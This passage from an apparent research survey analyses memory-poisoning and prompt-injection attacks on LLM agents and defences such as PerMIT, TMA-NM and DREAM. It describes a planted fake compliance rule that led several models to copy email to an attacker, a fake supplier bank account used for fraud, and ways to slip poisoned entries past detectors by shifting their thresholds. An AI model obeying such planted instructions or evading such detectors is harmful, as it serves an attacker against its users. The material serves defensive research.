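$$DT(\rho_1)=DT(\rho_2)\;\Rightarrow\;B(\rho_1)=B(\rho_2).$$

DT is the complete record of what the system displayed and what the gate decided, and B is the planning model's behaviour. If the displays and decisions are the same, the behaviour is the same, so hidden text can influence the agent only by changing those displays or decisions. The theorem doesn't cover false content that someone accepts at the gate.

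Lean 4, a program that checks mathematical proofs, verified both results for single-user runs of any length. It didn't check the community component or parts of the batch processing. The proofs assume correct source labels, entries that don't change after storage, and a display that shows exactly what the tool will receive. The action integrity result also assumes that acceptance reflects what the user wants, which a verifying model can get wrong.

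A formal guarantee also depends on the software that implements it. Jiang and colleagues found a bug in another defence, which was meant to block outgoing email once the agent had read untrusted text. The email search tool updated one record of the session's trust status, but the sending tool checked a different one. Two of 20 attacks succeeded in each of two set-ups with GLM-5.

They tested PerMIT on Trojan Hippo's benchmark with four main models. Attacks succeeded in 0% to 10% of cases when the gate accepted everything, and in none when a model verified the requests. Most of the protection in this test therefore came from the rest of the system, so the results are weak evidence of how reliably the verifiers recognise an attack. The verifiers also rejected 8% to 32% of harmless requests.

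### Sharing approvals in a community

PerMIT can also combine the approvals of many users. Once enough users have accepted a shared entry for a tool, PerMIT promotes the entry, and others may use it with that tool without confirming it. A qualifying rejection stops the promotion and starts a dispute, which the next users who need the entry decide by vote. In the main configuration, promotion takes ten approvals. In a dispute, up to 31 users vote, and 20 acceptances clear the entry or 12 rejections remove it.

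The probability that a poisoned entry gets through in one attempt is at most

$$(1-q)^{N-f}+P\left(X\ge m-f_s\right),\qquad X\sim\text{Binomial}(k-f_s,\,1-q).$$

Here q is the chance that an honest reviewer recognises the poison, N is the number of approvals needed, k is the size of the panel, and m is the number of acceptances needed to clear an entry. The attacker controls f identities, of which f_s can join the panel. The formula simplifies the published one by using the same q for ordinary reviews and panel votes.

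With q = 0.6, two attacker identities and one of them on the panel, the first term is 0.4⁸, or about 0.07%. The panel term is about 0.83%, for a total bound of 0.90%. Requiring more approvals would reduce only the smaller term. If reviewers recognised half of the poison, the bound would rise to 10.4%, according to an independent calculation with the same formula. Reviewers who share blind spots increase the risk, and an attacker who submits many entries has many chances to succeed.

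In a simulated community of 120 users, sharing saved each user 2.36 approvals on average, or 38%. Jiang and colleagues also let communities of up to 90 agents build shared notes for telephone support. They submitted 12 entries containing direct injections, and the community promoted none of them. With only 12 attempts, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%, and a plausible false statement might succeed more often than a direct injection.

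The shared notes improved results for two of the three models on telephone support but for none on banking tasks. On telephone support, all three models had higher average scores with unfiltered notes than with approved ones, though the two sets differed in length and content.

### A payment three weeks later

Suppose an attacker's web page claims that Acme, a supplier, has a new bank account. An agent reads the page and saves the new account number. Three weeks later, the user types "Pay Acme's invoice for $4,000."

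TMA-NM treats the saved account number as untrusted even if the agent has summarised the page it came from. When the agent proposes the payment, the monitor looks for two trusted sources that confirm the account, such as the company's supplier register and the bank's account check. If it doesn't find two, it asks the user to approve this payment of $4,000 to this account.

Under PerMIT, the planning model never receives the number. It puts a handle in the payment request, and the gate shows the user the number and its source. If the user rejects the number, the payment is not made. Under either system, the attacker gets paid if the user approves the number without checking it.

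Both systems also interrupt legitimate work, but in different situations.

| Situation | TMA-NM | PerMIT |
|---|---|---|
| Acme really has a new account, but only its website says so | Asks the user | Asks the user |
| The number comes from the company's trusted register | Pays without asking | Asks the first time |
| The user approved a payment to the web page's account last month | Asks again unless two trusted sources confirm it | Pays without asking |
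| The agent uses that approved account for another supplier's invoice | Asks again unless two trusted sources confirm it | Pays without asking |
| The user only wants to know Acme's account number | May repeat the false number, with its source | Can display it, but the planning model can't read it |

The fourth row shows the drawback of PerMIT's convenience. An approval covers a value and a tool, but not the purpose of the payment. With the community component, ten colleagues' approvals would also let an eleventh colleague pay the account without seeing the gate.

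The last row shows a gap in both systems. If the user reads the false number and types it into the next request, the number becomes trusted user input. PerMIT treats pasted text as untrusted, but it can't trace where the user learned a number they typed.

An agent that pays invoices overnight would have to leave such cases until someone is available. How often this would happen depends on how many values have two independent trusted sources, and Louck has no data on this from real deployments.

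### How often agents act on stored instructions

Both systems are designed to stop poison from causing an action after it enters the store. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (Leong, 2026) measured entry into the store and the resulting action separately on 29 hosted models, or endpoints, from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. A document in the agent's searchable files posed as a compliance rule that required all outgoing email to be copied to an outside address. The agent looked up and saved compliance rules in one session, did unrelated work in two more, and then had to draft a project status email. The email system was simulated.

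Seven endpoints emailed the attacker in at least nine of ten runs, eleven did so less often, and eleven never did. The published results add up to 410 runs. The agent stored the attacker's address in 309 of them and emailed it in 110, about 36% of the 309. Without the four endpoints that Leong tested 40 times instead of ten, the figure is 61%.

Some of the zeros were due to the task rather than to refusals. GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 usually stored the address but almost never sent any email, because the request asked only for a draft and supplied no content. When Leong supplied the content and asked them to send the email, GPT-5.4 also sent it to the attacker in all 20 runs, GPT-5.6-sol in five of 20 and Claude Haiku 4.5 in six of 20.

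Whether a run leaked also depended on what the agent had written to memory. For GPT-5.6-sol and Haiku, 11 of the 17 runs with a plain forwarding instruction in memory led to a leak. None of the other 23 did, and their memories contained a warning, a request to verify the rule first, or no mention of the address.

The main defence experiment used nine open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), chosen because they stored the instruction and acted on it. Without a defence, the attack succeeded in 89% of runs. Filters on the user's input and on retrieved documents made no meaningful difference, and extra security rules in the system prompt reduced the rate only to 78%. Only removing the tool for reading stored values worked, reducing the rate to zero on eight of the nine models. Blocking recall was not always enough, because some models could get the same instruction from another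 source. Blocking recall also removes much of the benefit of memory, and the experiment didn't measure performance on tasks that need recall.

In a smaller test, Leong marked recalled entries as not validated, but GPT-5.1 and GPT-4.1-mini each still emailed the attacker in all 50 runs. With a stronger instruction to treat memory as untrusted and use only email addresses from the user's current message, GPT-5.1 never emailed the attacker, but GPT-4.1-mini still did so every time. TMA-NM and PerMIT enforce rules about a memory's origin in software, so they don't depend on the model following instructions.

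### Weakening suspicious entries

An operator who finds that an attack has succeeded still has to repair the memory. *Forgetting is Not Always Bad* proposes DREAM, a method that reduces the influence of suspicious entries instead of deleting them. Each entry has a weight w between 0 and 1, and the system ranks entries by

$$w_i\cos(E(q),E(m_i)).$$

Between tasks, DREAM adds a little random noise to every entry's embedding and calculates a stability score R from three terms. The first is the similarity between the original and noisy versions, the second compares this with the noisy version's similarity to the store's average embedding, and the third is a rescaled form of the first. An entry is suspicious if

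$$R_i<\mu_R-\eta\sigma_R,$$

where μ_R and σ_R are the mean and standard deviation of all the scores and η sets the strictness. Repeated suspicion makes an entry's weight fall faster. The weight recovers if the entry looks stable and has proved useful in earlier tasks.

The table shows results with GPT-5.4-mini, without and then with DREAM.

| Attack and task | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
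| AgentPoison, health records (eICU) | 100% → 2.1% | 70.8% → 85.0% |
| AgentPoison, general questions | 60.0% → 0% | 26.2% → 61.2% |
| MINJA, health records (eICU) | 90.7% → 1.6% | 69.5% → 77.0% |
| MINJA, general questions | 90.8% → 12.0% | 28.5% → 58.4% |

DREAM didn't do best in the last row's test, where a language model that audited the memories reduced MINJA's success to zero. But DREAM took less than half of A-MemGuard's running time and used 38% fewer tokens on a batch of ten queries.

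The method assumes that only a small share of the entries are malicious, and the threshold shows why. Suppose all benign entries have one score and all poisoned entries a lower one. If p is the poisoned share, an independent calculation shows that the rule flags the poison only when

$$p<\frac{1}{1+\eta^2}.$$

At η = 2, detection fails once a fifth of the store is poisoned, because the poisoned entries lower the mean score and widen the spread. This happens even though the scores perfectly separate poisoned entries from clean ones.

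It is also unclear why the stability score should detect poison. Random noise has no preferred direction, so the expected similarity between an embedding and its noisy version depends only on the embedding's length. If the text encoder gives all embeddings the same length, the first and third terms can't distinguish poisoned entries from benign ones. The second term favours entries far from the average, which is where AgentPoison tries to put its poisoned entries. The paper reports that the combined score does separate the two groups in its tests, but that separation may depend on the encoder.

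Useful entries can also fade. An entry's weight falls by a factor of $e^{-\lambda}$ per cycle, where

$$\lambda=\lambda_0(1+ks)(1-c),$$

s is the level of suspicion and c the entry's record of usefulness. With λ₀ = 0.4 and k = 10, which worked best on health records, an entry with s = 1 and c = 0 keeps about 1% of its weight after one cycle. But an entry with no suspicion and no record of usefulness also fades, to 13.5% after five cycles. A note about a rare allergy could lose most of its influence before anyone needed it.

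### Deletion, rollback and derived entries

Suppose the company discovers the Acme fraud after the payment. Deleting the note with the false account number may leave behind a session summary that repeats the number and a payment procedure that uses it. PerMIT would also keep the trusted copy that the user's approval created. Even if the community voted to remove a shared entry, users' personal approvals would remain valid. Yang and colleagues found with MemoryDojo that such leftovers are common.

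DREAM scores each entry separately, so it doesn't solve this problem directly. A derived note in ordinary language may look stable, and its weight may even recover if tasks that used it appeared to succeed.

A rollback restores the whole store from a backup made before the agent read the page. This removes every derived entry in that store, including those whose origin nobody recorded, but it also removes three weeks of legitimate memories. The operator must know when the poisoning began, which is hard to determine if the entry did nothing for weeks. TMA-NM's log could help because it records each write and approval in a form that reveals later tampering. Neither deletion nor rollback recovers the money or removes copies in other agents' stores.

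A more selective repair follows the lineage links from the poisoned entry and deletes everything derived from it. This requires complete links, and a summary or a tool echo can break them. TMA-NM's labels survive both, but they show only that an entry had an untrusted source, not which one. Repair using the labels alone would therefore have to delete every untrusted entry, including all of the agent's web research.

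Some derived entries also mix good and bad information. If one sentence in a long summary is false, deleting the summary loses the rest, and rebuilding it requires the original sources. A-MEM makes repair harder because a new note can change the descriptions of its neighbours, and an operator can restore the old descriptions only if the system has kept them.

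## What the game leaves out, and other game models

In *MEMSAD*'s game, the defender commits first, knows what access the attacker has, calibrates on honest data, plays a single round and chooses only a threshold. Other models relax these assumptions. One, from a student project, deals with a memory store. The others concern image classifiers, security guards or AI systems in general, so they suggest how a memory game might change without proving anything about it.

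### When the attacker moves first

Lu, Kamath and Yu (2022), in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, make the attacker the leader. The attacker adds poisoned images to a training set, equal to 3% of its size, and the follower trains a classifier on the mixture. The attacker solves

$$\max_{D_p}\;L(D_v,w^*)\quad\text{subject to}\quad w^*\in\arg\min_w L(D_t\cup D_p,w),$$

where D_p is the poisoned data, D_t the clean training data, D_v a separate validation set, w the classifier's weights and L a measure of its errors. The follower only tries to fit the data it has. The attacker looks a step ahead and works out how each change to the poisoned images would alter the trained weights.

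The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy three classifiers lost on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

| Classifier | Attacker leads | Defender leads | Attacker leads, zero-sum version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 2.79 | 2.56 | 0.02 |
| Three-layer network | 1.50 | 1.06 | −0.03 |
| Convolutional network | 1.11 | 0.47 | −0.42 |

The attack did more damage when the attacker led. In the zero-sum version, the attacker tries to raise the same training loss that the follower lowers. That loss includes the poisoned images, so raising it doesn't necessarily cause errors on new images. Two of the classifiers improved slightly.

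The leader in a Stackelberg game is the player who commits first, even if the other player acts first. Kim and colleagues treat an auditor of training feedback as the leader, although people corrupt the feedback before the auditor can check it, because the auditor decides in advance how to choose which samples to check. A defender who sets a fixed filter on memory writes is the leader for the same reason. The attacker-first order fits a defender who responds to what is already in the store, for example by cleaning it after an incident, retraining a model on its entries or recalibrating a detector.

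If the defender recalibrates on the whole store after every write, an attacker can raise the threshold step by step. In the earlier calibration example with five benign entries, the threshold was about 0.495 and the detector rejected a candidate that scored 0.54. With recalibration, the attacker can first plant an entry that scores 0.49, which raises the threshold to about 0.527, and then one that scores 0.52, which raises it to about 0.56. The candidate that scored 0.54 now passes. With 50 benign entries instead of five, the first plant would raise the threshold by only about 0.004, so the attacker would need many more plants. *MEMSAD* avoids the problem by assuming that the entries used for calibration are benign.

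Moving second can also help the defender. In the invented game with texts A, B and C at λ = 2, the best fixed threshold gave a loss of 0.50. Suppose instead that the attacker must plant one text and the defender sets the threshold after learning which one. The defender would let A through, for a loss of 0.2, block B along with one benign entry in five, for a loss of 0.4, or block C with no loss. An attacker who wants retrievals therefore plants A. An attacker who wants to maximize the defender's loss plants B, even though no query would retrieve it. The game is no longer equivalent to a zero-sum one, because the attacker's choice now affects the false positive rate. In practice, a defender who knew which text was poisoned would delete it. A defender who sees only a mixture of good and bad entries is closer to the follower that Lu and colleagues studied.

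### When the defender doesn't know the attacker's access

A defender may not know whether to expect an attacker with write access or one who gets a single interaction. Game theorists handle this with several attacker types, each with its own options and probability. If type θ occurs with probability p_θ and achieves a retrieval success of ASR-R_θ(τ) with its best response to the threshold τ, the defender minimises

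$$\sum_\theta p_\theta\,\text{ASR-R}_\theta(\tau)+\lambda\,\text{FPR}(\tau).$$

The false positive rate appears once because the defender must set one threshold for everyone. Suppose, in the same invented game but with λ = 0.8, that the attacker has write access with probability 0.6 and can then plant text A, B or C. Otherwise, the attacker gets one interaction and can plant only C.

| Threshold | FPR | Loss, write access | Loss, single interaction | Expected loss |
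|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.4 | **0.32** | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.16 | **0.28** |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.50 | **0** | 0.30 |

The best threshold for the mixture is 0.50, although it isn't the best against either type alone. It is the best fixed choice when the probability of write access is between about 53% and 80%. The defender should use 0.40 above that range and 0.60 below it.

The compromise threshold depends on probabilities that a defender may be unable to estimate. A more cautious defender would prepare for an attacker with write access, as *MEMSAD*'s formal game does, and choose a threshold of 0.40. This limits the loss to 0.32 whichever attacker appears, whereas a threshold of 0.50 risks a loss of 0.36. In practice, *MEMSAD* addresses the same uncertainty by combining defences, using a watermark when entries arrive and running the similarity detector alongside it. Different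 components can then cover different attacker types without relying on one compromise threshold, but each added component can also reject benign entries.

### When the defender learns from what the attacker does

A defender could try to learn the attacker's type, rather than guess it, by watching how the attacker responds to different strategies. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) shows that an attacker can exploit this by manipulating what the defender learns.

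In their example, one guard protects two targets, and the defender loses 1 if an attack on either succeeds. The attacker gains 3 from a successful attack on the first target and 1 from a successful attack on the second. A defender who knows these gains guards the first target three quarters of the time, so the attacker expects to gain 0.75 from attacking either. If the attacker then chooses the first, the defender loses 0.25 on average.

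Now suppose the attacker behaves throughout as if both targets were worth 1. The defender learns to split the guard's time equally. The attacker chooses the first target and gains 3 × ½ = 1.5, twice as much as before, while the defender's average loss doubles to 0.5. Gan and colleagues prove that it is always optimal for the attacker to mislead the defender into playing the strategy that is safest against the worst possible attacker, a strategy the defender could have worked out without learning anything.

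Gan and colleagues propose that the defender commit to a policy for using what it learns. In the example, a defender who learns that an equal split is best could guard the second target 49% of the time instead of 50%. An attacker who wants to keep up the pretence must then attack the second target and gain 0.51, which is less than the 0.75 it would gain by behaving honestly. For a finite list of attacker types, they give an efficient algorithm for finding the best policy. In their simulations, a defender who ignored manipulation lost little when types were drawn at random, but much more when the list included a type with interests exactly opposed to the defender's.

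This result doesn't transfer directly to memory. Under payload invariance, the defender doesn't need to learn the attacker's payoff, so the attacker gains nothing by lying about it. But the similarity detector does learn from the history of queries, and an attacker who shares the agent can flood it with irrelevant queries or raise the detector's threshold by sending a query that closely matches one of the benign entries used for calibration.

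Suppose the defender scores each of 50 such entries by its similarity to the closest query and recalibrates as the history changes. The scores have a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.047, so the threshold is 0.494 with κ = 2. If one new query raises a single entry's score from 0.40 to 0.90 and leaves the others unchanged, the outlier increases the standard deviation and the threshold rises to about 0.58, according to an independent calculation. The detector then accepts a poisoned entry that scores 0.54. The deployed score would move less because it also averages in the similarity to all queries.

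To guard against this, a policy loosely based on Gan and colleagues' work might limit how many queries each user contributes, or how far the threshold can move in a day. Either rule would also make the detector adjust more slowly to a real change in what people ask.

### Writing now and profiting later

An attacker who plants an entry today may not benefit from it for weeks, and can't be sure which of the steps in between will fail. In a 2026 course project at Stanford, three students modelled this as a two-phase problem and trained an attacker to solve it.

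In the first phase, the attacker, a small language model, chooses six features of a false memory about a user's finances, including which fact to change, how to frame the change and how confident to sound. A fixed program turns these choices into an entry and writes it to the memory store. In the second phase, a simulated user asks about that fact, and an assistant answers using five retrieved memories, the user's profile and, in about half the cases, partial account records. The attacker succeeded too rarely to learn from success alone, so the students also rewarded it for getting the entry retrieved and for framing it convincingly.

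In the final test of 600 attempts, the assistant retrieved the false entry 96.5% of the time but used the false value in only 53 answers, or 8.8%. In a separate baseline test, it retrieved entries with randomly chosen features 14.4% of the time, so training made a large difference to retrieval. The retrieval rate is high partly because training rewarded retrieval.

Success depended heavily on which fact the attacker tried to change. The attack succeeded 24% of the time for the size of a paycheck, 19% for the rent, and never for a subscription price or a budget goal, although retrieval was nearly perfect for these too. An attacker who considered only retrieval, as payload invariance implies they can, could therefore pick a fact that never works. The attack succeeded less often when the assistant had partial account records (6.8%, compared with 10.7% without them), but the difference could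 be due to chance.

This is student work on one synthetic assistant, and small models from a single family played the attacker, the victim and the judge. It models only the attacker's half of the game, because the assistant never changes its defences and the attacker learns a best response to them. The attacker writes directly to the memory store and gets one move, so the students call the task a one-step decision problem. In a fully sequential game, the attacker could see that an entry had failed and plant a better one, while the defender could delete entries or tighten the filter between sessions.

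Models of such back-and-forth exist for jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a language model to ignore its safety training. Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, describe one by Han and Zhu, who represent the successive prompts and defensive responses during an interaction as a tree and use Stackelberg reasoning to guide an automated defence. A model of memory poisoning would also need to include the contents of the memory store as a state, because they carry the effect of one conversation into the next.

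### How much discovery and repair is enough

Majumdar and Chavan consider a defender who keeps testing an AI system and repairing the weaknesses found, and they ask when this is enough. Their paper is about attacks on AI systems in general and doesn't discuss memory stores.

Its first result concerns a fixed list of N possible attacks and rests on three conditions. Every attack that still works has at least a probability ε of being discovered in each round of testing, each discovery leads to an effective repair, and later updates never undo a repair. If T is the round by which the defence stops every attack, then

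$$P(T>t)\le N(1-\varepsilon)^t.$$

The right-hand side shrinks towards zero, so the defence is eventually complete. How long this takes depends on how many attacks each repair stops. If each round uses one of 1,000 attacks, chosen at random, and each repair stops only that attack, the expected time is about 7,500 rounds. If the attacks fall into ten equal families and each repair stops a whole family, the expected time is about 29 rounds.

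The guarantee is weaker when the list keeps growing, as it does when a system accepts longer inputs. The defence still stops each attack eventually, but at any moment some other attack may work.

Two of the conditions may not hold for memory. Recalibrating a similarity detector can raise its threshold, which undoes a repair by readmitting a text the detector used to reject. Whether an attack works also depends on what else is in the store, so an attack that fails today because of competing entries may succeed after a clean-up removes some of them. A defender would have to test attacks against many possible stores.

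The second part of the paper is a Stackelberg game. The defender commits to a discovery rate d, at which testing finds a weakness before anyone exploits it, and a repair rate f, at which the defender ends a successful attack. The attacker sees both and chooses a search effort x. If r is the attacker's rate of discovery per unit of effort, the attacker wins the race with probability rx/(rx + d). With a benefit of v per unit of time and a cost of c per unit of effort, the attacker's expected payoff is

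$$\frac{v}{f}\cdot\frac{rx}{rx+d}-cx.$$

The first fraction is the benefit over the average time until repair. Maximising the payoff shows that the attacker doesn't try at all when

$$d\,f\ge\frac{vr}{c}.$$

Discovery and repair can therefore substitute for each other. In the paper's example, vr/c is 4 and both rates start at 1, so the defender could deter the attack by quadrupling either rate or doubling both.

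Deterrence isn't always worth its cost. The table uses one of the paper's settings, in which a unit of discovery costs 1.5, a unit of repair costs 2, and a unit of time under attack costs the defender 8. The totals are calculated from the paper's formulas.

| Defender's choice | d | f | Chance of compromise | Expected time compromised | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra investment | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 4.00 |
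| Cheapest overall | 1.09 | 1.63 | 33% | 0.20 | 3.03 |
| Cheapest deterrence | 2.31 | 1.73 | 0% | 0 | 3.43 |

The defender does best to tolerate some attacks and spend mostly on ending them quickly. When the best strategy is to fund both capabilities without deterring the attacker, cheaper repair shortens a compromise but doesn't change its probability. An attack success rate wouldn't reflect that improvement.

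The repair rate, f, is most relevant to memory because a poisoned entry keeps working until someone removes it. If nobody audits a store, f is close to zero, and almost no amount of testing beforehand would deter an attacker. The model also implies that an operator can discourage attacks by finding and deleting poisoned entries faster, even without a better filter on writes.

The model also spreads the attacker's benefit evenly over time, although a single fraudulent payment does all its damage at once. Repair may be incomplete if the agent has already derived other entries from the poisoned one. The numbers are illustrative, and the paper's simulations check its formulas, not how real attackers behave.

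### Where to spend a limited number of checks

Kim and colleagues instead start from the constraint that a defender can't examine everything closely. A Stackelberg security game extends the earlier example of one guard and two storerooms to any number of guards and targets. For each target, each player's payoff depends on whether the target is protected.

Their paper proposes three uses in AI safety: choosing which pieces of training feedback to audit, dividing human and automated reviewers among fields such as coding, medicine and law, and deciding which model to trust with which task. It reports no experiments on these uses, and agent memory isn't one of them.

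A defender could use the same method to choose which memory entries get an expensive check, such as review by a person. Suppose an agent saves 100 entries a day about payments and 100 about preferences. A poisoned entry that gets through does 10 units of damage in the first group and 2 in the second. Reviewers can check 60 entries a day, and they catch every poisoned entry they check. If they check 30 from each group, the attacker targets payments and the expected loss is 10 × 0.7 = 7. If they use all 60 checks on payments, the loss falls to 4, and payments are still the better target. A defender should check preferences only when more than 80 checks a day are available. With 100, the best split is about 83 for payments and 17 for preferences, which makes the expected loss about 1.7 for either target.

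The example assumes one poisoned entry. If reviewers check 60% of entries about payments and an attacker plants three, at least one gets through with probability 1 − 0.6³ = 78%, and the expected loss returns to almost 8. As with random thresholds, unpredictable checks help much more if the attacker faces consequences for being caught once.

Kim and colleagues name two difficulties that would also arise with memory. The defender needs estimates of how much harm each target could cause, which are hard to obtain. Some weaknesses consist of several steps and don't correspond to a single target. For example, a false claim could be split over several harmless entries, and a reviewer might check and approve each one.

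### If the defender could also choose provenance rules

The defender in *MEMSAD*'s game can't choose a provenance rule, which limits what the agent may do with entries from certain sources. Adding that option alone wouldn't be enough, because the defender's loss counts retrievals. A rule that lets the agent retrieve an entry but not act on it without approval would leave that loss unchanged.

A game that includes such rules could start from the earlier version of the loss that counts only harmful actions, and add the cost of interrupting people. One possible loss, which is a sketch and not a published model, is

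$$a(\pi)\,\text{ASR-R}(P_\tau)+\mu\,\text{FPR}(\tau)+\nu\,I(\pi),$$

where π is the provenance rule, a(π) the probability that a retrieved poisoned entry leads to the harmful action under that rule, and I(π) the share of legitimate actions that need approval. As before, μ is the weight on false positives, and ν is the weight on interruptions.

Suppose the attacker can plant texts A, B and C through a web page, and μ is 0.4. Without a rule, the agent acts on half of the poisoned entries it retrieves. If a rule requires users to approve those actions, they wrongly approve a fifth of them, so the rate drops from 0.5 to 0.1.

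| Threshold | FPR | ASR-R | Loss without the rule | Loss with the rule, before interruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.4 | 0 | **0.16** | 0.16 |
| 0.50 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | **0.05** |

The rule raises the best threshold from 0.40 to 0.60, so the filter no longer rejects any benign entries. The rule is worth adding if the loss from interruptions is less than 0.11. A defender who added the rule but left the threshold at 0.40 would incur that loss for no benefit, because the filter already blocks all three texts at that threshold.

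Rewording a text helps the attacker much less when the text's origin decides what the agent may do, so the attacker has more reason to take over a trusted source or persuade the user to approve the action. The game would then need to include not only the texts an attacker can plant, but also the channels open to the attacker and how hard each one is to compromise. Payload invariance would fail, because the same text's action rate would depend on the channel.
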